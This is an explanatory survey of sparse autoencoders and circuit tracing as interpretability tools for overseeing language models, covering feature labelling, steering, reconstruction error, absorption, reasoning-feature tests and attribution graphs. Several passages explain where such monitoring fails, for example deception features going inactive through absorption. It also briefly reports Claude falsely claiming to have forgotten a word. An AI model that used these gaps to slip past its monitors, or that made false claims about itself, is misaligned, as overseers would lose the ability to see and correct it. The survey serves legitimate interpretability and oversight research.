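Dictionaries have to be this large because most concepts are rare. Templeton and colleagues looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary was likely to have a feature for a concept only if the concept appeared often enough in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Without that feature, the SAE may still represent the concept by combining others. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

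Researchers outside the large companies mostly use smaller dictionaries. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a public SAE for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. But cost is becoming less of an obstacle. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how to train an SAE with just over a million features on a single graphics processor, based on tests with two small models.

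### How a feature gets its name

After training, a feature has only a number. To label it, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, collect the passages in which the feature is strongest and look for what they have in common. Nearly all the passages collected for feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude dictionary mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can't label millions of features by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels from similar evidence.

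A feature's label needs to be checked on text that wasn't used to produce it. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude only the label, asked it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new tokens, and compared the predictions with the real values. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations per feature for a handful of features, from 0 (the label has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the label fits the text cleanly). The labels nearly always fit the text when activations were strong, but less reliably when they were weak. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

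The same pattern is easier to measure for an alphabet, because a program can identify exactly which tokens belong to it. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken's data but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. The feature was also inactive on some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activated a different feature. An analyst who looked only at the first feature might have thought the script had briefly disappeared.

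Labels often need several rounds of correction. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It wasn't a general feature for typing errors either, because it was not active on "rihgt" in an ordinary English sentence. It was active on correctly spelled code that divided by zero. They settled on the label "code error", and added that the feature probably doesn't cover every kind of error. A label based only on the first example would have been wrong, and automatic labels for millions of features aren't checked this carefully.

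### Testing the name by steering

These checks concern when a feature is active, while steering tests whether it also affects what the model does next in a way that fits its name. Templeton and colleagues fixed the code-error feature at three times its highest recorded strength while Claude read a correct program, and Claude responded with an error message. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value while Claude read a program with a bug, Claude gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. They also turned up a feature for addition while Claude read a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

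These results are impressive because SAE training doesn't use the language model's output, and no term in the loss rewards directions that change behaviour in a sensible way.

Researchers can also remove a feature. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, published in October 2026, does this by subtracting the contributions of a chosen set of features from the original activation:

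x′ = x − (the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the chosen features)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is its strength. Removing feature 3 in the worked example gives (3, 0.5, 0). The 0.5 that the SAE did not reproduce stays in place, so the experiment changes only what the researcher meant to change. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* gives this as the reason for editing the original activation instead of the reconstruction.

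Steering with SAEs doesn't always work well. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda found a single feature in GPT-2 XL that made text angrier more effectively than an existing steering direction. Their results for weddings were mixed, and the SAE's version of the existing wedding direction worked slightly worse than the original.

Very strong steering also puts a model into states it may never reach in normal use. When Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. They cautioned that this doesn't mean the model would write such things in ordinary operation. Steering results are good evidence that a feature is named correctly, but much weaker evidence of what the model is inclined to do.

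### What an analyst sees

In one prompt, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. Their display coloured each token more deeply where a feature was stronger. Four of the features appear below. The ranking leaves out features that respond mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

| Feature label | Where it was active | Rank by average strength | Among the two largest effects on "sad"? |
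|---|---|---|---|
| Need or desire to be alone | From "alone" onwards | 1 | Yes |
| "Be" in "want to be" | "be" | 2 | No |
| The word "alone" | "alone" | 3 | No |
| Sadness | "John feels" | Below 3 | Yes |

The prompt never mentions sadness, so the sadness feature shows an inference that the model made before writing anything. An analyst who read only the strongest entries would have found two features about particular words and missed this one.

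In a longer example, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Templeton and colleagues switched features off one at a time and confirmed that those for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five that mattered most to the answer "Sacramento". Those two features ranked only 70th and 97th by strength, and only three of the ten strongest features were also among the ten with the largest effects. A list sorted by strength is therefore a poor guide to what produced an answer. The researchers describe even this example as somewhat cherry-picked.

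The length of the list is also a problem. With 300 active features per token, a thousand-token transcript produces up to 300,000 entries for one layer, many of them about punctuation or word forms. Researchers shorten the list by grouping related features. One method uses contrasting prompts. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude several questions about itself, such as how it felt, and kept the features that were active for these but not for a question about the weather. These included features for robots, ghosts, being trapped, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it.

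Features can also be grouped by direction, since those that point almost the same way tend to have related meanings. The Alcatraz feature, for example, is close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Another reason to group features is that the boundaries between them depend on the size of the dictionary. The smallest Claude dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. An analyst who followed only one of those eleven could easily miss a reference to the city.

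After grouping related features, the analyst can add up their strengths at each token and plot the total along the transcript. A peak in the total for a deception group shows which of several thousand tokens to read first. But the plot can mislead if the features were poorly chosen. For example, if all the deceptive prompts used to find the group were about spies, the total may also rise for an honest account of espionage.

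### Newer designs and whole turns

Several newer tools also produce a sparse list of features but differ from a standard SAE in their inputs or outputs. A transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward layer from its input, which makes it useful for tracing computations. A crosscoder takes activations from several layers, or from two versions of a model, and reconstructs them all from one shared list. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2025) instead trains one ordinary SAE on activations from every layer, so that the same feature can appear at different depths. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides ready-made SAEs and transcoders for the open Gemma 3 models.

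Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, note that standard SAEs often pick up concepts tied to a particular token. Their version rewards some of its features for staying at a similar strength from one token to the next, which favors features that track something lasting, such as a topic, over features that track a single token, such as a comma.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations of all the tokens in a conversation turn and trained an SAE to reconstruct that average. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token, while preserving topic, tone and other lasting properties. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active for a turn of any length. An ordinary SAE with 128 active features per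 token would produce 3.8 million entries for a 30,000-token document.

In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95. The ordinary SAE returned features for digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE returned "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". These labels are much more useful to an overseer, although the researchers chose the example because it showed the contrast well.

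They also compared the turn-averaged list with an ordinary list, which ranked features by their peak strength, on 2,000 turns. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged list as the more complete description in 79.7% of direct comparisons. But that list leaves out the odd details that make a turn recognisable, so when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it chose correctly 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged list and 95% with the ordinary one.

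Some of those details are essential for oversight. In a turn of 2,000 tokens, the activation at a single "not" contributes only one part in 2,000 to the average. The turn-averaged list also can't show where in the turn something happened. It seems best to use it for a first pass over long transcripts, then apply an ordinary SAE to the passages that look suspicious. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, say that their colleagues at Anthropic had already used groups of features, identified with contrasting prompts, for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, but still found studying transcripts this way unwieldy.

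### What an entry on the list supports

Suppose the loan model's list contains a feature labelled "female applicant" at the token just before the decision, at 80% of the highest strength recorded for that feature. An auditor can conclude that the model probably represented the applicant strongly as a woman at that point. The auditor has to compare the strength with the feature's own record because a strength of 5 may be high for one feature and low for another. To find out whether gender affected the decision, the auditor would need to use steering.

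Alarming labels require the same caution. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, seeking power and hiding one's strength until the right moment, but warned that knowing about lies is different from lying. A feature for dangerous AI might be active just because the model is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

One great advantage of an SAE over a probe is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Templeton and colleagues told Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, though it can't forget a word that is still in its context. The list of active features just before that answer included one for inner conflict and dilemmas, which they hadn't expected. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't really forget anything.

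## What the list of features leaves out or gets wrong

The inner-conflict feature helped to explain Claude's false claim only because the dictionary happened to contain it and its label was close enough to suggest the next experiment. An overseer can't count on either, because a list of features can omit a concept or describe it wrongly and usually still look just as tidy.

### The cost of an imperfect reconstruction

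Researchers often grade an SAE by its fraction of variance explained (FVE). A score of 1 means the reconstruction matches every activation exactly, and 0 means it is no better than guessing the average activation every time. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 0.65 for their three Claude SAEs, so up to 35% of the variation may have been missing from their lists of features.

FVE counts all errors of the same size equally, although some affect the model's output far more than others. A better test is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction, run the later layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. In 2024, Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

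Many papers report a more flattering figure called "loss recovered". Suppose a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the SAE's reconstruction, and 12 with the whole activation set to zero. The SAE has then recovered (12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 97% of the loss. The percentage is this high only because setting the activation to zero does so much damage. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) objects to this kind of reporting because losses get harder to reduce as they fall, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, basically agreed. Neel Nanda also thought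 the point was right, but warned that converting a loss into computing power is difficult, so the exact factor is uncertain.

The missing part is partly predictable, which it couldn't be if it were only random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear formula that predicts an SAE's error from the activation. It predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may miss much of the same information. An overseer can't read what is in the error but can compute its size at every token, and should trust the list less where the error is large.

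### Concepts without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The model must hold information about the others somewhere, or it couldn't have named them. That information may be in a combination of broader features, in a different layer or in the reconstruction error.

This makes it hard to draw any conclusion from a concept's absence. If the loan model's list contains nothing about gender, the model may have ignored gender, or the dictionary may have no feature for the way gender came up. Dictionaries mostly miss rare concepts, and the situations that worry overseers most, such as a model discovering a flaw in its own monitoring, are rare in ordinary text.

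### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several, as the San Francisco feature did. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three. One responded mainly to digits, another mainly to letters, and the third to strings that decode into ordinary text, which nobody had thought to look for. Splitting can be informative, but it also means that no dictionary size is the right one.

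Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) studied features for the first letter of a word, because a program can check the first letter of any word. One feature seemed to respond to words that begin with S, but it was inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included the information that the word begins with S.

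Absorption results from the pressure to keep the list of features short. Suppose the direction (1, 0) means "begins with S" and (0, 1) stands for everything else the model represents about "short", so that the activation on "short" is (1, 1). Two separate features can reproduce this activation exactly, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. So can a single feature pointing halfway between them, at strength 1.41. The single feature incurs a smaller L1 penalty and takes up one place in a top-k list instead of two. Training therefore favours it, even though the general "begins with S" feature is then inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in tests on hundreds of SAEs, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

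This could easily mislead an auditor. A dictionary might have a general feature for deception and a specific one for forged invoices. When a model writes a forged invoice, the general feature may be inactive because the specific one already carries the information. A plot of the deception feature would then show no activity. If the auditor removed that feature, the model would keep forging, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that it wasn't representing deception. Grouping the two features would help, but only if the auditor knew that the invoice feature belonged in the group.

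### A different dictionary from each run

SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data, and matched up the features. Only about 30% appeared in both dictionaries. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than top-k ones, so the top-k rule, which avoids understating feature strengths, seems to make this problem worse.

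Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, but that nobody should treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses. This seems right, and it weakens any audit based on a single dictionary. If an auditor finds no feature for a suspicious concept, retraining the SAE might produce one. Features that recur across several runs deserve more confidence, though one that appears only once may still correspond to something real.

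### Labels that flatter the dictionary

Even a feature that exists and is active at the right time may have the wrong label. Since nobody can check millions of labels, researchers usually score a random sample. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) that this gives every feature equal weight, although some are active far more often than others.

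Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features. Nobody can find a good label for 100 of them, and each of those is active on half of all tokens. The other 9,900 have excellent labels, and each is active on one token in 200. In a random sample of features, about 99% would have good labels. But an average token activates about 50 features from each group, so about half the features an analyst sees on that token would lack a good label.

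A good average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned, because SAEs trained on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, can score about as well. This may be because a random network preserves much of the structure in its input. For example, a feature for the word "the" is easy to find and label in both trained and random networks.

### The search for reasoning features

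The most ambitious labels describe the model's thinking. Several studies claim to have found features that are active only when a model is really working something out. An overseer could use such features to tell whether the model is working out an answer or rationalising one.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features that were active mainly around words people associate with reasoning. They interpreted some of these features as uncertainty, exploration and reflection, and found that strengthening them made a model's written reasoning longer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, transplanted features from a run where a model reasoned step by step into one where it answered directly. This made the correct answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one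 with 70 million.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, compared a small DeepSeek model's activations when it wrote out its reasoning and when they kept the reasoning blank. They trained a separate SAE for each condition, both at layer 13 and with 65,536 features. When the model wrote out its reasoning, a few features were very active. The strongest, feature 4416, averaged 75.2 on easy maths problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones, which the researchers took as a sign of a stable route for reasoning that doesn't depend on difficulty. When they suppressed the three most active features, the model's mathematical formatting deteriorated, and it tended to ramble and repeat itself.

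The suppression results show that these features affect the output, but not that they carry out reasoning. A feature for the style of written reasoning, or for mathematical notation, would also be about equally strong on easy and hard problems, and suppressing it would damage the formatting too. Cheng and colleagues chose the features by total activity, which is a poor guide to what produces an answer, as the Sacramento example showed. Because they trained a separate SAE for each mode, some of the differences between the modes may come from the SAEs rather than the model.

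### Trying to prove the label wrong

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reasoning from the words that usually accompany it. Models often write "wait" or "let's break this down" when they reason, so a feature that responds to "wait" will be much more active on reasoning than on ordinary prose. A researcher who compares the two kinds of text could easily mistake that feature for a feature of reasoning.

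Ma and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect this mistake. Suppose an activation during reasoning has one part that is always the same, such as a cue for "wait", and another that varies with the problem and the phrasing. Both parts have a length of 2, but the cue lies along one direction, while the varying part is spread evenly over 100 others, with a strength of 0.2 in each. If the feature directions are perpendicular and the L1 penalty is λ = 1, the SAE minimizes its training loss by subtracting 0.5 from every strength and setting anything below 0.5 to zero. The cue stays on the list at 1.5, and the whole varying part disappears. They proved that, on average, more of the varying part is lost as the number of directions grows, even with a perfect dictionary, and gave a similar result for top-k. They present this as a simplified model that motivates the experiments, since it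 leaves out how SAEs learn.

The researchers tested 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. For each configuration, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 ordinary ones and kept the 100 features whose activity differed most, measured in standard deviations. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words and short phrases that activated each feature most. A feature that tracks reasoning shouldn't activate just because those words are present.

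In 45% to 90% of cases, depending on the configuration, they did. That range includes small effects, down to a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting the words. The results for three configurations show how much the strictness of the cut-off matters:

| Model and layer (mathematical reasoning texts) | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
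|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |

Ma and colleagues gave a sample of the features that passed this test to Gemini 3 Pro, which searched for counterexamples in up to ten rounds per feature. Gemini looked at the passages that activated a feature, proposed an explanation for what activated it, and wrote text that fitted the explanation but contained no reasoning. The text counted as a counterexample if the feature reached at least half its highest activation on the original examples. Gemini also reworded real reasoning without changing its meaning, and a rewording counted if activation fell below a twentieth of that highest value.

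None of the 248 features passed the test. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to formal phrases like "We are given". This is strong evidence against the labels, but the test is severe, because a capable model with ten attempts could probably find odd exceptions for many features whose labels nobody disputes. The result also covers only single features. Ma and colleagues allow that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, or represent it in a form that no single direction captures.

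They also tested whether strengthening three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B would improve its reasoning, and it did not. Strengthening one of them cut the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would earn about 25%, so the steering may have damaged the model's ability to give any usable answer. A large change in score under steering therefore doesn't show that a feature has anything to do with reasoning.

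Researchers build feature groups for deception or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested) by contrasting texts in the same way. Deceptive text has its own typical words, so these groups need the same kind of test. Before relying on a group's total, an auditor could add those words to honest text and reword deceptive text to remove them.

### Sparse features against simple probes

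An overseer who already knows what to look for can instead use a probe that reads the full activation, which takes less compute than an SAE. Smith and colleagues compared such probes with probes that read only an SAE's feature strengths. They tested how well each kind detected harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that hadn't appeared in the training examples.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about twenty features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones, and training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on new requests than the probe on the original activation. This suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information needed for the task,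 so better labels couldn't have fixed the problem.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found much the same across 113 datasets, a broader test than a single task. The researchers deliberately included conditions that might favor SAEs, such as training data with very few examples or wrong labels. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement. Results like these led DeepMind's team to give SAE research a lower priority.

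But a linear probe can find only what its labelled examples describe. Smith and colleagues themselves found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing accidental patterns in poor datasets, such as a difference in style between harmful and harmless examples that a probe might learn by mistake. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend a division of labour in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. This division is fair because an incomplete dictionary can still contain a surprise worth following up, and missing features do less harm when nobody treats the list as complete. An auditor checking for a known concept, such as whether the loan model tracks gender, should start with a probe.

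### Reading the neurons themselves

All these problems come from training a second network to describe the first. If people could read the original neurons, they wouldn't need a dictionary. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that they mostly can. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped introduce the idea of superposition, so he is arguing against his own earlier work.

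The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a neuron for V-shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. The model's late layers are in fact obscure, which Cammarata attributes to faults in its design. When he retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and data, he found at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

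He thinks most of what still looks like an arbitrary mixture in language models comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related meanings as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Zvi Mowshowitz describes another in *I Can See Everything* that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. The Bengali text and the strings turned out to be "pr" words too once they were translated and decoded.

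In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles." He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that the 90% figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

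These numbers are far from Bricken's finding that a rater could make no sense of a typical neuron, but some of the difference comes from the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The tools have improved, but the question has also changed. Mowshowitz likewise cautions against reading 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that he thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

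Nanda's complaint about definitions is serious, because someone clever enough can find a theme in almost any collection. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show how a hidden theme can explain a jumble, but it also shows how easy it is to supply a theme afterwards. Researchers can settle this by writing the description first and using it to predict how the neuron will respond to new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, takes this approach and reports that neurons are predictable from short descriptions. The counterexample search that Ma and colleagues used on SAE features would be a good further test.

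Some support comes from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Its automatic description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. Neurons may therefore seem obscure partly because their labels describe only their inputs.

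Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with SAE features.

Neurons avoid several failures of SAEs. They are part of the model, so they don't change when a researcher trains a new dictionary, and together they reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers exactly. But a list of neurons doesn't describe what attention adds to the residual stream. The list is also very long. Tigges and colleagues found that one model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts they tested and set the others to zero. A pseudonymous group applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models in its first post,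 *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

This comes to about 4,600 neurons per layer across that model's 62 layers, compared with fewer than 300 features per token in the Claude dictionaries. The comparison is rough because the two lists describe different things in different models, but it suggests that SAE lists are short partly because they leave a lot out. Cammarata's answer to the length of the neuron list is that AI agents can read it, and that each neuron gets easier to understand as more of the neurons around it are explained.

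Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were correct. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that understanding some of what each neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could help carry out a harmful plan when it is active together with one for socks. A list of features has the same limitation, because it shows which features are active at a token but not how the model combines them.

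## From active features to the steps of a computation

Suppose a feature dictionary had no gaps and every label were right. At one token, the strongly active features include "user", "lying", "suspect" and "test". This list is consistent with both "I suspect the user is lying about the test" and "the user suspects I am lying in the test", and an overseer would react very differently to these two thoughts.

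The list of active features is ambiguous because it treats the activation as a sum, which has no order. It doesn't show who suspects whom, whether a "not" applies to the lying or to the suspicion, or whether the test gave rise to the suspicion. The lists for earlier tokens help a little, since they show where each feature first became active, but the model may have drawn a conclusion that appears nowhere in the text.

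If the model responds differently to the two situations, its activations must differ somewhere. A dictionary could capture the difference with a feature for the whole situation, such as "the user suspects the assistant of lying", but it would need a separate feature for every combination of a relation and the two things it connects. With a hundred relations and a thousand people or things that could be on either side, there are 100 million combinations, about three times the number of features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Even with such a dictionary, a list of active features wouldn't show what the model did with them.

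Circuit tracing is a method for finding which features produced which others, and how they led to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### A stand-in for the feed-forward layers

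An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model, so it can't show how a feed-forward layer turned one set of features into another. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input, so their features can replace the layer's neurons. A researcher can then follow the output of one feature directly to the input of the next.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. In simplified notation:

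a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of its feed-forward part. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. Training reduces the prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

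Letting features write to many layers makes the results much shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features mostly just activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced all seven steps to features in layer 1. The shorter version is easier to read but may misrepresent the model. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the shorter version omits it.

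Ameisen and colleagues replaced every feed-forward output in an 18-layer research model with the transcoder's prediction, and called the result a replacement model. They tested it on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely token in 50% of cases. The test excludes easy predictions, but a replacement model that disagrees with the original this often can't explain it by itself.

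For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. At every layer and token, they measure the difference between the real feed-forward output and the predicted one, and add it back as an "error node". They also reuse the attention weights and the vector-rescaling factors that the original model computed for that prompt. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

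### Drawing and pruning the graph

With the attention weights and rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the computation. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. The weight of the arrow from a source feature s to a target t is:

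A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The first factor, a(s), is the strength of the source on this prompt. The second, w(s→t), is how much one unit of that strength raises the target's input, counting every route that doesn't pass through another feature. Some routes stay at one token in the residual stream, while others go through attention to a later token.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has three inputs, with these invented numbers:

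| Source | Strength | Effect per unit | Weight of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error node | (no separate strength) | (no separate figure) | 0.4 |

The weights add up to 3.0. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, "Texas" is active at strength 3, and two thirds of its input comes from "Dallas". The error node supplies 0.4, which nobody can trace further back because no arrows lead into error nodes.

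A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software removes the less important ones. It ignores the sign of each arrow's weight and converts the weight into a share of the target's total input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength. If "Dallas" supplies 0.67 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.6 of the input to the output "Austin", the path's strength is about 0.2. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows.

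A researcher then labels the remaining features and groups those that have the same effect on this prompt. When the 18-layer model completed the abbreviation of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to different uses of the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues treated them as one because only the initial D mattered for the abbreviation. On a prompt about digital cameras, they might have had to keep them separate.

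Because the graph describes the corrected replacement, its arrows are only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. They often flip the sign of the group's value. In the table above, flipping "Dallas" changes its contribution from 2.0 to −2.0, which brings the total to −1.0 and switches "Texas" off. Setting "Dallas" to zero instead would leave a total of 1.0, and "Texas" would stay active.

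Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in the right order. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later. In the case studies, the researchers tended to intervene at the layers where the effect was largest, so those successes are somewhat weaker evidence than they look.

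### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

The graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital. That group and the Texas features together activate "say Austin". Direct arrows also run from Dallas to Austin, so the model takes the intermediate step and a shortcut at the same time.

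The interventions support this account. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model stopped naming capitals.

They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the features for California. Then, on the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is good evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, since features taken from another prompt worked in place of the original ones. For places that aren't US states, the substituted features sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

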